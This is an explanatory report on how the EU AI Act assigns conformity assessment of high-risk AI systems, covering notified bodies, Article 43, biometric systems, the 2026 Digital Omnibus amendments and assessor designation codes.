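# Third-party conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems

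## What conformity assessment is

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, service or organisation meets requirements set in advance. Governments have long required it for goods that can injure people, such as lifts, boilers and medical devices. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) extends this requirement to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the person or organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into use. For some of these systems, an independent body must carry out the assessment, which is then called third-party conformity assessment. The Act takes most of its assessment procedures from older product law.

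### How a product gets its CE marking

*Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a note from the British accountancy institute ICAEW, lists toys, drones, medical equipment and pressure equipment among the goods that carry the CE marking. For example, a company making a steel vessel to hold high-pressure gas in a chemical plant designs the vessel, calculates whether the walls and welds will hold, and gathers the drawings, calculations and test records into a file called the technical documentation. The vessel must then go through the assessment procedure that the law prescribes for its class. Manufacturers of less hazardous vessels carry out the procedure themselves. For the dangerous ones, the law requires a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved and reported to the European Commission. Its engineers review the design and check the finished vessel or the factory's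 quality procedures. Medical devices follow the same pattern, so a manufacturer can assess a plain bandage alone but needs a notified body for a pacemaker.

Once the procedure has shown that the vessel complies, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and fixes the CE marking to the vessel. The notified body's number follows the marking if that body took part in controlling production. Importers must make sure that the manufacturer completed the procedure. Distributors must check for the marking and the papers, and national authorities can demand the file after the vessel has gone on sale. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template for EU laws on particular products, sets out these rules.

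The CE marking is the manufacturer's own statement, though people often take it for official approval. By affixing it, the manufacturer declares that the product meets every applicable requirement and takes full responsibility for that, whether or not a notified body was involved. The legislature reasoned that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore best placed to carry out the whole assessment.

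### Who assesses, and what they do

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020). In a first-party assessment, the person or organisation that supplies the object checks it. A second party has an interest in the object as a user, like a chemical company that sends its own engineer to the vessel factory to inspect the object before paying. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the object.

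These definitions depend on control, so some assessors who look independent are not third parties. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control performs a first-party assessment, whatever the consultant's reputation. So do outside testers whom an AI company hires and directs. Payment alone does not make an assessment first-party, since notified bodies also charge the manufacturers they assess. ISO/IEC lists regulators that protect consumers as examples of second parties, because they represent the interests of users. A government laboratory can therefore be entirely independent of the manufacturer and still not count as a third party, which is relevant to the US government's testing of unreleased AI models.

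The activities also have separate names. Testing determines a characteristic of an object by a set procedure, such as filling the vessel with water, raising the pressure above the working level, and checking whether it leaks or deforms. Inspection leaves more room for judgement. An inspector examines the welds and decides whether they meet detailed requirements or, relying on professional experience, general ones. An auditor gathers information and compares it with requirements fixed beforehand, often to assess a way of working, such as the factory's procedure for training its welders. Certification, which comes after these activities, is a third party's formal statement that the object fulfils the requirements. When the manufacturer makes the statement, it is called a declaration. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, and good test results do not lead to one until somebody has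 decided that they satisfy a requirement.

Assessors must themselves be checked. Accreditation is a third party's statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in specified tasks. It covers only those tasks, so a laboratory accredited for pressure tests has not shown that it understands software. In 2008 the European Union made accreditation the preferred way for assessors to prove their competence. National authorities may instead evaluate an assessor themselves, but they must then send documentary evidence to the Commission and the other member states. Those states also have a period in which to object before a new notified body starts work, because it may offer its services throughout the EU. The legislature tightened these rules after finding that the earlier criteria, which varied between product laws, had not produced uniformly high performance.

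### The EU product-safety model

The 2008 decision divides the work among legislators, engineers, assessors and public authorities. Where possible, legislators set only "essential requirements", which state the required result and leave the technique open. For example, a law can require a vessel to withstand its working pressure with a margin of safety without specifying the thickness of the steel.

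Harmonised standards supply that kind of detail. For example, a standard for pressure vessels can give a formula for calculating wall thickness from the pressure, the diameter and the strength of the metal. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a manufacturer who follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat the requirements it covers as met unless someone shows otherwise. The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer may meet the requirements by other means, and the legislature is supposed to word each requirement precisely enough for an assessor to judge compliance without a standard. A member state that finds a standard inadequate can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw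 the reference.

The assessment comes next, before the product goes on sale. The decision sets out procedures, called modules, that range from least to most stringent. Legislators choose among them according to the type of product and the risk, and are meant to avoid modules too burdensome for the hazard. After the sale, market surveillance authorities take over. A manufacturer who has reason to believe a product does not comply must correct it, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from users. *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022) explains how to apply these laws. ICAEW describes the guide as key to interpreting them, though not legally binding.

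The decision is a political commitment that does not bind later legislators, who may depart from it where a sector needs something else. Still, the European Union expressly tied its rules for high-risk AI systems to the 2008 framework. Its stated reason for legislating was to protect the single market. Some member states had begun to explore national rules on AI, and diverging rules would have split the market and left companies unsure of their obligations. Uniform rules would let a compliant system circulate throughout the Union, as the product framework already did for goods. That framework had also expanded to cover software. According to BSI's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules*, a page from the British standards body, it directly influenced the newer medical-device rules, which emphasise software and the competence of notified bodies.

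Product law does not fit AI perfectly, because it developed around injury and damage, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Engineers can agree on how much pressure a weld should bear, but a standards committee is not well suited to decide how much a hiring tool's results may differ between groups of job applicants, because that is partly a question of law and politics.

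### Two kinds of high-risk system

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the use it serves.

The product route is based on Annex I of the Act, which lists existing EU product laws. A system falls under this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product. For example, software that reads medical scans can itself be a medical device. A controller that shuts a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high is a safety component.

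*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance. Because the provider states the intended purpose, this test alone would be easy to avoid, so the legislature kept a second test under which a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

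The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Few of its articles apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, for which the requirements are to be introduced through each sector's own legislation. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

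An AI system can be classed as high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists sensitive applications in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system meets set conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that judgement. High-risk status does not in itself require an outside assessor, and among Annex III systems only biometric ones can currently need assessment by a notified body.

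Apart from the Section B products, both kinds must meet the same requirements:

- **Article 9:** a risk management process that runs through the system's whole life.
- **Article 10:** training, validation and testing data of adequate quality, with checks for bias.
- **Article 11:** technical documentation from which an assessor can judge compliance.
- **Article 12:** automatic logs of events while the system runs.
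- **Article 13:** instructions clear enough for deployers, the organisations that use the system, to interpret its output.
- **Article 14:** a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stop it.
- **Article 15:** an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Much of the assessment concerns documents and procedures, which an assessor audits more than tests. Where a measurement is possible, the Act sets no threshold. Following the EU's 2008 framework for product legislation, it makes "appropriate" accuracy an essential requirement and leaves the number to standards, most of which are still unfinished.

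### Systems and models

The Act requires conformity assessment for AI systems, not AI models. A system is the usable product built around a trained model, with an interface, data sources, safeguards and a stated purpose. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside this definition. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the full definition.

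Suppose one company uses a language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and another uses the same model to build an app that suggests recipes. Only the ranking tool is high-risk and needs an assessment. Its provider is responsible for the whole system, including a model it did not train and may not be able to examine. The Act therefore requires a written agreement under which the model's supplier gives the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply.

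General-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, come under a separate chapter of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research page updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Assessing each therefore requires different evidence. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon does not show whether the ranking tool treats older applicants fairly.

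### When the rules apply

Under the original Act, the high-risk requirements would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. An amending regulation postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

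The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. Standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) and guidance were late, so providers lacked practical ways to show compliance. Member states were also late in setting up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. The legislature concluded that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs more than was justified.

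The Commission first proposed a more flexible timetable. According to Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements would have taken effect six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available for Annex III systems, and twelve months after for Annex I systems, with the present dates as outer limits. Telecoms companies wanted a year after the standards were in place. The technology association CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates, while the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. The Commission estimated that its version would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but made no separate impact assessment of the proposal. The final version sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, and the requirements will bind providers in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

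The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone the article on assessment procedures. However, providers do not yet have to meet the requirements that those procedures are used to check.

The start dates also leave out many systems already in use. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union applies this test to the first unit of a given type and model, so a provider that sells one copy of an Annex III system in November 2027 can keep selling copies for years without an assessment, as long as the design stays the same. This approach suits products such as pressure gauges better than software, which providers update constantly, and much will depend on which updates authorities treat as significant. Providers and deployers of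 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

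## Which AI systems need an outside assessor in the EU

Article 43 of the Act determines who must check a high-risk AI system. The answer depends on whether a product law covers the system, what use the provider intends and, for some systems, whether the provider has followed harmonised standards. It does not depend directly on how much harm the particular system could do.

### The questions in order

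*Article 43*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the provision, shows the amended article beside the old wording. Together with the rules on which systems are high-risk, the amended article can be reduced to six yes-or-no questions.

1. Is the system a product, or a safety component of a product, under a law listed in Annex I, and does that law require a third-party assessment of the product because of risks to health or safety? If no, go to question 4.
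2. Is that law in Section A of Annex I? If no, Article 43 does not apply, and the sector's own legislation determines who assesses the product.
3. Does the product law let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess the product itself, and has this manufacturer also applied standards or common specifications that cover every AI requirement? If both are true, it may assess the product itself. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
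4. Does Annex III list the system's use, and does the system fall outside the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk? If no, the Act requires no conformity assessment.
5. Is it one of the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III? If no, the provider uses internal control, which means that it assesses the system itself.
6. Has the provider fully applied harmonised standards or, where these are missing, common specifications? If yes, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If no, it needs a notified body.

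### Biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers three kinds of biometric system. Remote biometric identification systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other traits with a reference database. Biometric categorisation systems use such traits to sort people by sensitive characteristics. Emotion recognition systems use them to infer emotions or intentions. Point 1 does not cover biometric verification, the one-to-one comparison a phone makes when it checks its owner's face.

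A notified body becomes compulsory for these systems in four situations:

- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- A harmonised standard exists, but the provider has not applied it or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published the reference to a standard with a restriction. The notified body is then compulsory only for the restricted part.

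The first situation matters most at present. If neither standards nor common specifications are in place on 2 December 2027, every new high-risk biometric system will need assessment by a notified body. Once they are in place, a provider can avoid outside assessment by following them. Outside assessment is therefore a substitute for standards, and the requirement could affect fewer systems each year as standards appear.

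Article 43 is less clear about what happens when the standards cited in the Official Journal cover only some of the AI requirements, such as risk management and logging but not accuracy. It expressly lets a product manufacturer assess itself only if standards cover all the requirements, but its paragraph on biometric systems contains no such condition. The stricter reading, that providers of biometric systems also need full coverage to assess themselves, seems better because the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements a standard covers. However, a provider could argue the opposite.

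The provider can normally choose any notified body. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

### Jobs, credit, education and the other listed uses

Internal control is the only procedure for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every listed use except biometrics. A provider may still hire an outside auditor, and a customer may insist on it, but the auditor's report has no legal effect under Article 43.

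The provider also decides whether a listed system qualifies for the exemption from high-risk status. The exemption covers a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. It never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them by automatically processing their personal data. A provider that relies on the exemption must register the system, and authorities can ask to see the provider's reasoning.

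### Products under Annex I

For products in Section A, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law, and that single assessment also covers the AI requirements.

A system is high-risk by this route only if the product law requires a third-party assessment, yet Article 43 allows some manufacturers of such products to do the assessment themselves. Both rules can apply because a product can count as requiring third-party assessment even when its own manufacturer may lawfully do without one. For example, a toy normally needs an outside examination, but not if its manufacturer has followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. The European Union explained in the 2026 amendment that the high-risk classification does not take this choice away.

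The manufacturer may use the option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering every AI requirement. Osborne Clarke's comparison of the 2024 text with the version amended in 2026 shows that this condition was already in the original. The amendment added the statement that a manufacturer need not choose outside assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system. In practice, the older condition may matter more for some years, since a toymaker that follows every toy standard still cannot use the option if the AI standards are missing.

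### What the 2026 amendment changed for products

The new Article 6(1a) lists what the narrower definition of a safety component excludes: convenience, efficiency, performance, and non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation and quality control. An AI system does not count as a safety component merely because it is built into a regulated product.

In a lift, for example, dispatch software that predicts where passengers will be waiting and sends cabins there only improves performance. A camera system that keeps the doors open while somebody stands between them prevents injuries, so it is a safety component. But the dispatch software is also a safety component under Article 6(1b) if a fault in it could move a cabin while its doors are open. The text does not specify how likely or how direct the danger must be, and manufacturers and authorities will probably disagree about this. None of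 this affects an AI system that is itself the regulated product, such as diagnostic software.

Article 6(1c) excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals. For example, AI detection software in a wireless smoke alarm clearly serves safety, but it is not high-risk by this route if the alarm needs an outside assessment only because of its radio link. The rule makes sense because it stops radio law from triggering AI obligations, but it also means that the high-risk category depends heavily on the structure of older product laws.

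The amendment also requires the provider of a system that falls under both annexes to follow the procedure in the Section A product law, even if the system is biometric. Previously, the article did not specify which procedure had priority.

The largest change was machinery's move to Section B. The European Union justified it by citing possible overlaps between the AI Act and the machinery law, and the sector's need for simpler rules. Article 43 therefore no longer applies to machines, and the machinery law alone determines whether a manufacturer needs a notified body. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law, which must also cover quality management and monitoring after sale. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will also gain a presumption of conformity under the machinery law.

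### Whether medical devices will follow machinery

On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted by a large majority to have the amendment also move medical devices to Section B, according to Medical Device Network, a trade publication. The Council wanted devices to remain under both laws, and its position prevailed, according to the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, which expressed some regret at the outcome.

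Under the final text, manufacturers get a smaller concession. The Commission may limit AI Act requirements for products when the matching requirements in a Section A law already give equal or better protection. It must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. A device manufacturer would still need its notified body, which would have fewer separate AI requirements to check.

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill, COM(2025) 1023, which would revise the medical device rules and move devices to Section B. According to a European Parliament summary (2025), the bill's title includes a change to "the list of Union harmonisation legislation", meaning the list in Annex I. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report of 5 June, describes the aim as a single framework for devices that contain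 AI, with a limited role for the AI Act. Several member states supported this. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements for the sector.

The revision is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In June Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that it would vote in December. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's press release *Medizinprodukte*. Parliament and the Council must still agree on one text, so devices remain in Section A for now.

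A move would not end outside assessment of devices, because the device law has its own requirement for notified bodies. But these bodies would no longer check the AI Act's requirements directly, only those that the Commission had written into device law. MedTech Europe, whose members pay for such checks, gives the example in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* of AI software that helps to detect cancer in tissue samples. The manufacturer must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, so the association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful check for patients. This is a fair complaint about overlapping requirements, but less so about procedures, since Article 43 already combines the two assessments. TÜV-Verband, whose members sell independent checks, warns that the Council's version would mean fewer of them and weaker AI safety requirements.

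According to the Council of the European Union, the revision would make the involvement of notified bodies more proportionate to a device's risk. If some software no longer needs third-party assessment under device law as a result, it will also stop being high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act, because that classification depends on the device-law requirement.

### Five systems

If a football club uses cameras to search the crowd for people banned from the stadium, the system performs remote biometric identification, because it compares faces with a database and the spectators do nothing to take part. The provider of such a system needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If the system is intended for the police, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body, and the Act's separate restrictions on live facial recognition for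 law enforcement also apply. A turnstile that only checks season-ticket holders against the photographs on their tickets performs verification, which is not on the list.

A tool that screens CVs falls under the employment heading of Annex III. If it scores or ranks applicants, it profiles them, so the provider cannot use the exemption from high-risk status. The provider still assesses the tool itself, without an outside assessor. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, in which case it would need no conformity assessment.

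Software that reads X-rays is a medical device. Under device law, most software that informs diagnosis falls into a class that requires assessment by a notified body, which also checks compliance with the AI requirements. The manufacturer cannot avoid this assessment by following standards, because device law has no such option for these classes. If the pending revision passes along its current lines, a notified body will still assess the software, but only under device law.

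An AI component that stops a factory press when it detects a hand near the blade is clearly a safety component, but since July 2026 the machinery law has governed its assessment. That law has its own list of items that always need a notified body, including safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A component that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits this description. It is less certain whether a component whose model stays fixed after sale does, so its manufacturer should find out whether it needs a notified body before planning to assess the component itself.

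A product that infers customers' moods from their faces falls under the biometric heading, so it faces the same conditions as the stadium cameras. Software that infers mood from written messages falls outside that heading, because the definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, and no assessment can make a banned use lawful. If the product is a medical device, such as software that detects signs of distress in a patient's face, the provider follows device law under the new rule on overlaps. The amendment has no matching rule for Section B products, such as a car that infers its driver's mood.

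### The emergency exception

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow a high-risk system into use in its country before the conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health, the environment or key infrastructure. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. The permission is temporary, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object.

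In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before they ask for permission. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. For products in Section A, only the exceptions in the product laws apply.

### The dispute over self-assessment

Seven of the eight headings in Annex III never require an outside assessor. The legislature explained in the original Act that professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but the listed systems posed risks of a different nature, so it considered it sensible to limit third-party assessment, at least for an initial period.

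Experience with medical devices partly supports this caution. According to the Council of the European Union, shortages appeared and manufacturers withdrew critical devices after the current device laws took effect. Legislators extended the transition periods several times. The Commission wants to make certification cheaper and more predictable, but several member states warned that lower fees for small manufacturers could endanger the finances of notified bodies, some of which are small companies themselves. Requiring certification for every hiring and credit-scoring tool would create a similar demand for assessors in a field that has far fewer of them. Member states were late in setting up the system even for the current, narrower requirement.

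Immature standards are a weaker argument for self-assessment. Without agreed thresholds, two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same hiring tool, and a certificate might suggest more certainty than is justified. But a provider assessing itself lacks the same thresholds and has a commercial interest in the result. Article 43 requires an outside assessor for biometric systems when standards are missing. For a tool that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit, the provider assesses itself even without standards, and so decides what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

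The main objection to the present design is that outside assessment mostly follows the older product laws, so it covers X-ray software and lifts. Systems that affect equal treatment, income or liberty mostly fall outside those laws, so their providers do their own assessments. The biometric exception is also hard to reconcile with the legislature's reasoning. If certifiers know too little about risks to rights to assess hiring systems, they also know too little to assess emotion recognition.

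Public authorities can check systems that providers have assessed through internal control. Market surveillance authorities may demand a provider's documentation, and under the 2026 amendment national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through them. These powers matter, but authorities usually use them after a system has reached the market. Complaints are an unreliable way of finding faults, because a rejected applicant may never learn that an AI tool was involved.

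The Commission can extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8 by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Neither will be easy to judge soon, because providers do not have to meet the requirements until December 2027. There is no record yet of how well they assess themselves, and assessors have little reason to build capacity for work the law does not require.

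## Who may assess: notified bodies, public authorities and the AI Office

An assessor needs a member state's approval to issue certificates under the AI Act, and the approval covers only the kinds of AI system it lists. The provider usually chooses and pays the approved assessor, called a notified body. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead. The AI Office is responsible for assessing some systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model, and some that form part of very large online platforms.

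### From application to approval

A testing company in Lisbon that certifies radio equipment and wants to assess software that infers people's emotions from their faces and voices must apply to the notifying authority in its home country, Portugal. Every member state must have at least one such authority. According to *Article 28*, as published online by the European Commission, a notifying authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, and the officials who examine an applicant may not also decide whether to approve it. A member state may leave the examination and later monitoring to its national accreditation body.

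In its application, the company describes the assessment work it would do, the procedures it would follow and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It attaches an accreditation certificate, if it has one, and the documents from its approval for radio equipment. The old and new wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 29* shows that, since the 2026 amendment, such documents may "expedite" the new approval as well as support it.

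Accreditation is optional, but a company without it must give the authority documentary evidence that it meets every requirement. Accreditation bodies use general standards for assessors. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue page for a technical report on AI conformity assessment, lists several, including ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that audit management systems. The Lisbon company would need to be able to do both kinds of work, because the procedure for biometric systems covers the provider's quality management system as well as the technical documentation.

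If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence, according to the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke. If nobody objects, the company can start work. After an objection, the Commission consults the company and the member states concerned, then decides whether the approval is justified. The Act sets no deadline for the national authority's earlier examination, which could take much longer than either objection period.

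### The conditions in Article 31

The European Commission's *Article 31*, from the same online edition, contains the conditions for approval. The company must have legal personality under the law of a member state. (An assessor from outside the EU can qualify only if its country has an agreement with the Union.)

A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors, and of anyone else in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. As worded, this ban covers all high-risk systems, including those the body does not assess, so a company that sells its own CV-ranking tool could not certify emotion-recognition software. The body may still use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations.

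The article also bars a notified body from consultancy that might conflict with its independent judgement. A company that helps a provider write its technical documentation clearly cannot assess that documentation, but it is less clear whether it could advise one provider and certify another. The rules make sense, but they reduce the supply of assessors because many of the people who know most about AI systems build them or advise those who do. The provider's fee does not count as a conflict, though that does not settle whether paid assessors are reliable.

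A notified body must have permanent access to sufficient administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant AI systems, of data and of the Act's requirements. The article does not set a minimum number of staff, specific qualifications or a practical test, so much depends on how strictly each national authority interprets "sufficient". Other member states can object to a weak approval, but they judge it from documents.

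A notified body needs "appropriate" liability insurance, for which the AI Act sets no minimum sum, unless its member state assumes the liability or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. Its staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the notifying authorities of the country where they work. Its confidentiality procedures must also cover its committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors. The body needs suitable cybersecurity because a provider's files can contain trade secrets and personal data.

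### Using subcontractors

If the Lisbon company has no laboratory for measuring how often the software misreads people's expressions, it can subcontract those tests with the provider's agreement. It must make sure that the laboratory meets the requirements of Article 31 and inform the notifying authority. The company remains fully responsible for the results and needs enough expertise of its own to judge them. It must keep the documents on the laboratory's qualifications and work for five years after the subcontract ends.

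Subcontracting only partly solves a shortage of experts, because a laboratory that develops high-risk systems for other clients would fail the independence test, just as the company itself would.

### The codes in Annex XIV

An approval uses codes to list what the body may assess. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added these codes to the AI Act as Annex XIV.

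| Family | What the codes identify | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Product (AIP) | The Section A product law that covers the system | AIP 0102 to AIP 0112, one for each law |
| Biometric (AIB) | The kind of biometric system | AIB 0201 remote identification; AIB 0202 categorisation; AIB 0203 emotion recognition |
| Technology (AIH) | The technique behind the system | AIH 0101 expert systems and other symbolic AI; AIH 0201 to 0205 conventional machine learning; AIH 0301 generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models; AIH 0401 other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

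The product codes start at 0102 because machinery, which used to be point 1 of Section A, has moved to Section B.

A body combines a product or biometric code with a technology code. To assess an emotion-recognition system built on a general-purpose model, the Lisbon company would need AIB 0203 and AIH 0301. It would not need AIH 0204, the code for image and video systems, to assess the model's part in the system, because the conventional machine-learning codes exclude general-purpose AI. But if the system used a separate, conventional model to find faces in the video, a cautious authority might also require AIH 0204.

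If the software were a medical device, its provider would follow device law, and the assessor would need AIP 0111, the medical-device code, along with AIH 0301. Annex XIV leaves open whether the assessor would also need AIB 0203. It would be odd if it did not, because a body could then assess emotion recognition in patients without showing that it understood the technology.

The European Parliament and Council intended the codes to ensure that notified bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they assess. But conventional machine learning has five technology codes, divided mostly by type of data, while a single code covers all generative AI, from text to video. A body with expertise only in language models could apply for the same code as one with expertise in image generators. Agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, are also hard to classify.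 AIH 0401 mentions them but covers only technologies outside the other codes, and an agent built on a general-purpose model already fits AIH 0301. The Commission can revise the list by delegated act. A body that wants to add a code to its designation must go through the application and objection procedure again.

### Bodies that already assess products

Under the 2026 amendment, a body can file a single application for approval under both a Section A product law and the AI Act, and go through one examination. The body sends the application to the authority responsible under the product law, which also acts as the AI Act authority for this purpose unless the member state designates another. A body approved under several Section A laws needs to apply only once, and its AI Act designation then covers all of them.

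This works only if the product law itself provides for a single application. The amending regulation's explanatory recitals mention the two medical-device regulations as examples, subject to the same condition. The procedure does not help a newcomer that wants to assess only biometric systems.

Existing product assessors may also, for a transitional period, check compliance with the AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. To do so, a body must show that its existing approval included a check of its independence, integrity, competence and staff against the matching paragraphs of Article 31. Those paragraphs require knowledge of AI, which an authority that approved a lift inspector ten years ago had little reason to check. On a strict reading, many existing bodies therefore do not qualify.

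It is also unclear when the power ends. Article 43 requires bodies to apply by 28 January 2028, but does not specify what happens while an application is pending. The recitals describe a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end in late January 2028 even for a body still waiting for a decision. If the recitals are right, the power will expire six months before the requirements for Annex I systems bind providers on 2 August 2028, and will have served only for early assessments. Allowing a body that applied in time to continue until the authority decided would be more useful, and consistent with the wording of Article 43. But Annex XIV supports the stricter interpretation, because it reserves assessments for bodies designated under the AI Act. Manufacturers would be wise to ask their assessor about its plans well before 2028.

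### Monitoring and loss of approval

The Act sets no expiry date for a notified body's approval, but the body must update its evidence whenever relevant facts change. It must also show the notifying authority its files on request, including documents from providers.

If the notifying authority has sufficient reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties, it must investigate and hear the body's response. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's approval. If it does, the body has 10 days to tell the providers concerned. The authority must also work out which certificates are affected, report to the Commission and the other member states within three months, and make the body suspend or withdraw any certificate issued improperly.

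Other certificates can survive. After a withdrawal they remain valid for nine months if two conditions hold:

- The authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Another notified body takes immediate responsibility for them in writing and completes its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal.

That country's authority can extend the nine months by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total. After a suspension, the provider may have to find another body to take over temporarily. A body that plans to stop work must give at least a year's notice.

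These rules work only if another body has the right codes. If only one or two bodies can assess emotion recognition on general-purpose models, withdrawing an approval could force sound products off the market, so an authority may hesitate. A shortage of assessors could therefore weaken supervision of the existing ones.

The Commission can investigate a notified body itself and ask the member state to act. If the state does nothing, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's approval. It needs this power because a certificate is valid throughout the Union, so one lenient national authority can affect every other country. The Commission must also bring notified bodies together in a coordination group, which could help them interpret the requirements consistently.

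### When a public authority does the assessment

When a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, which authority it is depends on who will use the system. For police and migration systems, Article 74 of the Act requires member states to designate a data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions. For systems used by EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

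The rule applies only to biometric systems that go through outside assessment. It does not cover other police and migration tools, such as software that evaluates evidence or helps to examine asylum claims.

A public authority has no commercial reason to keep a provider as a client, and using one keeps confidential police information within the public sector. But the same authority also enforces the rules after the system is in use. If a face-recognition system turns out to misidentify people from one ethnic group far more often than others, the authority may have to admit that its own assessment was wrong. Article 43 does not require the authority to separate its assessors from its enforcement staff.

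### When the AI Office is responsible

Article 75(1e), which the 2026 amendment added, makes the AI Office responsible for the pre-market assessment of certain high-risk systems. It works as follows:

1. The provider applies to the Commission for the assessment.
2. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body designated under the AI Act, which acts on the Commission's behalf.
3. The notified body tests and assesses the system to verify that it meets the Act's requirements.
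4. The provider pays the notified body directly for its work.

If the notified body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect. The Commission selects the body, but the provider pays for the assessment. The Act does not set out how the Commission should select a body or what the body may charge. Because the Commission "shall entrust" the work to notified bodies, it apparently cannot do the assessment with its own staff, and a shortage of notified bodies would delay these systems too.

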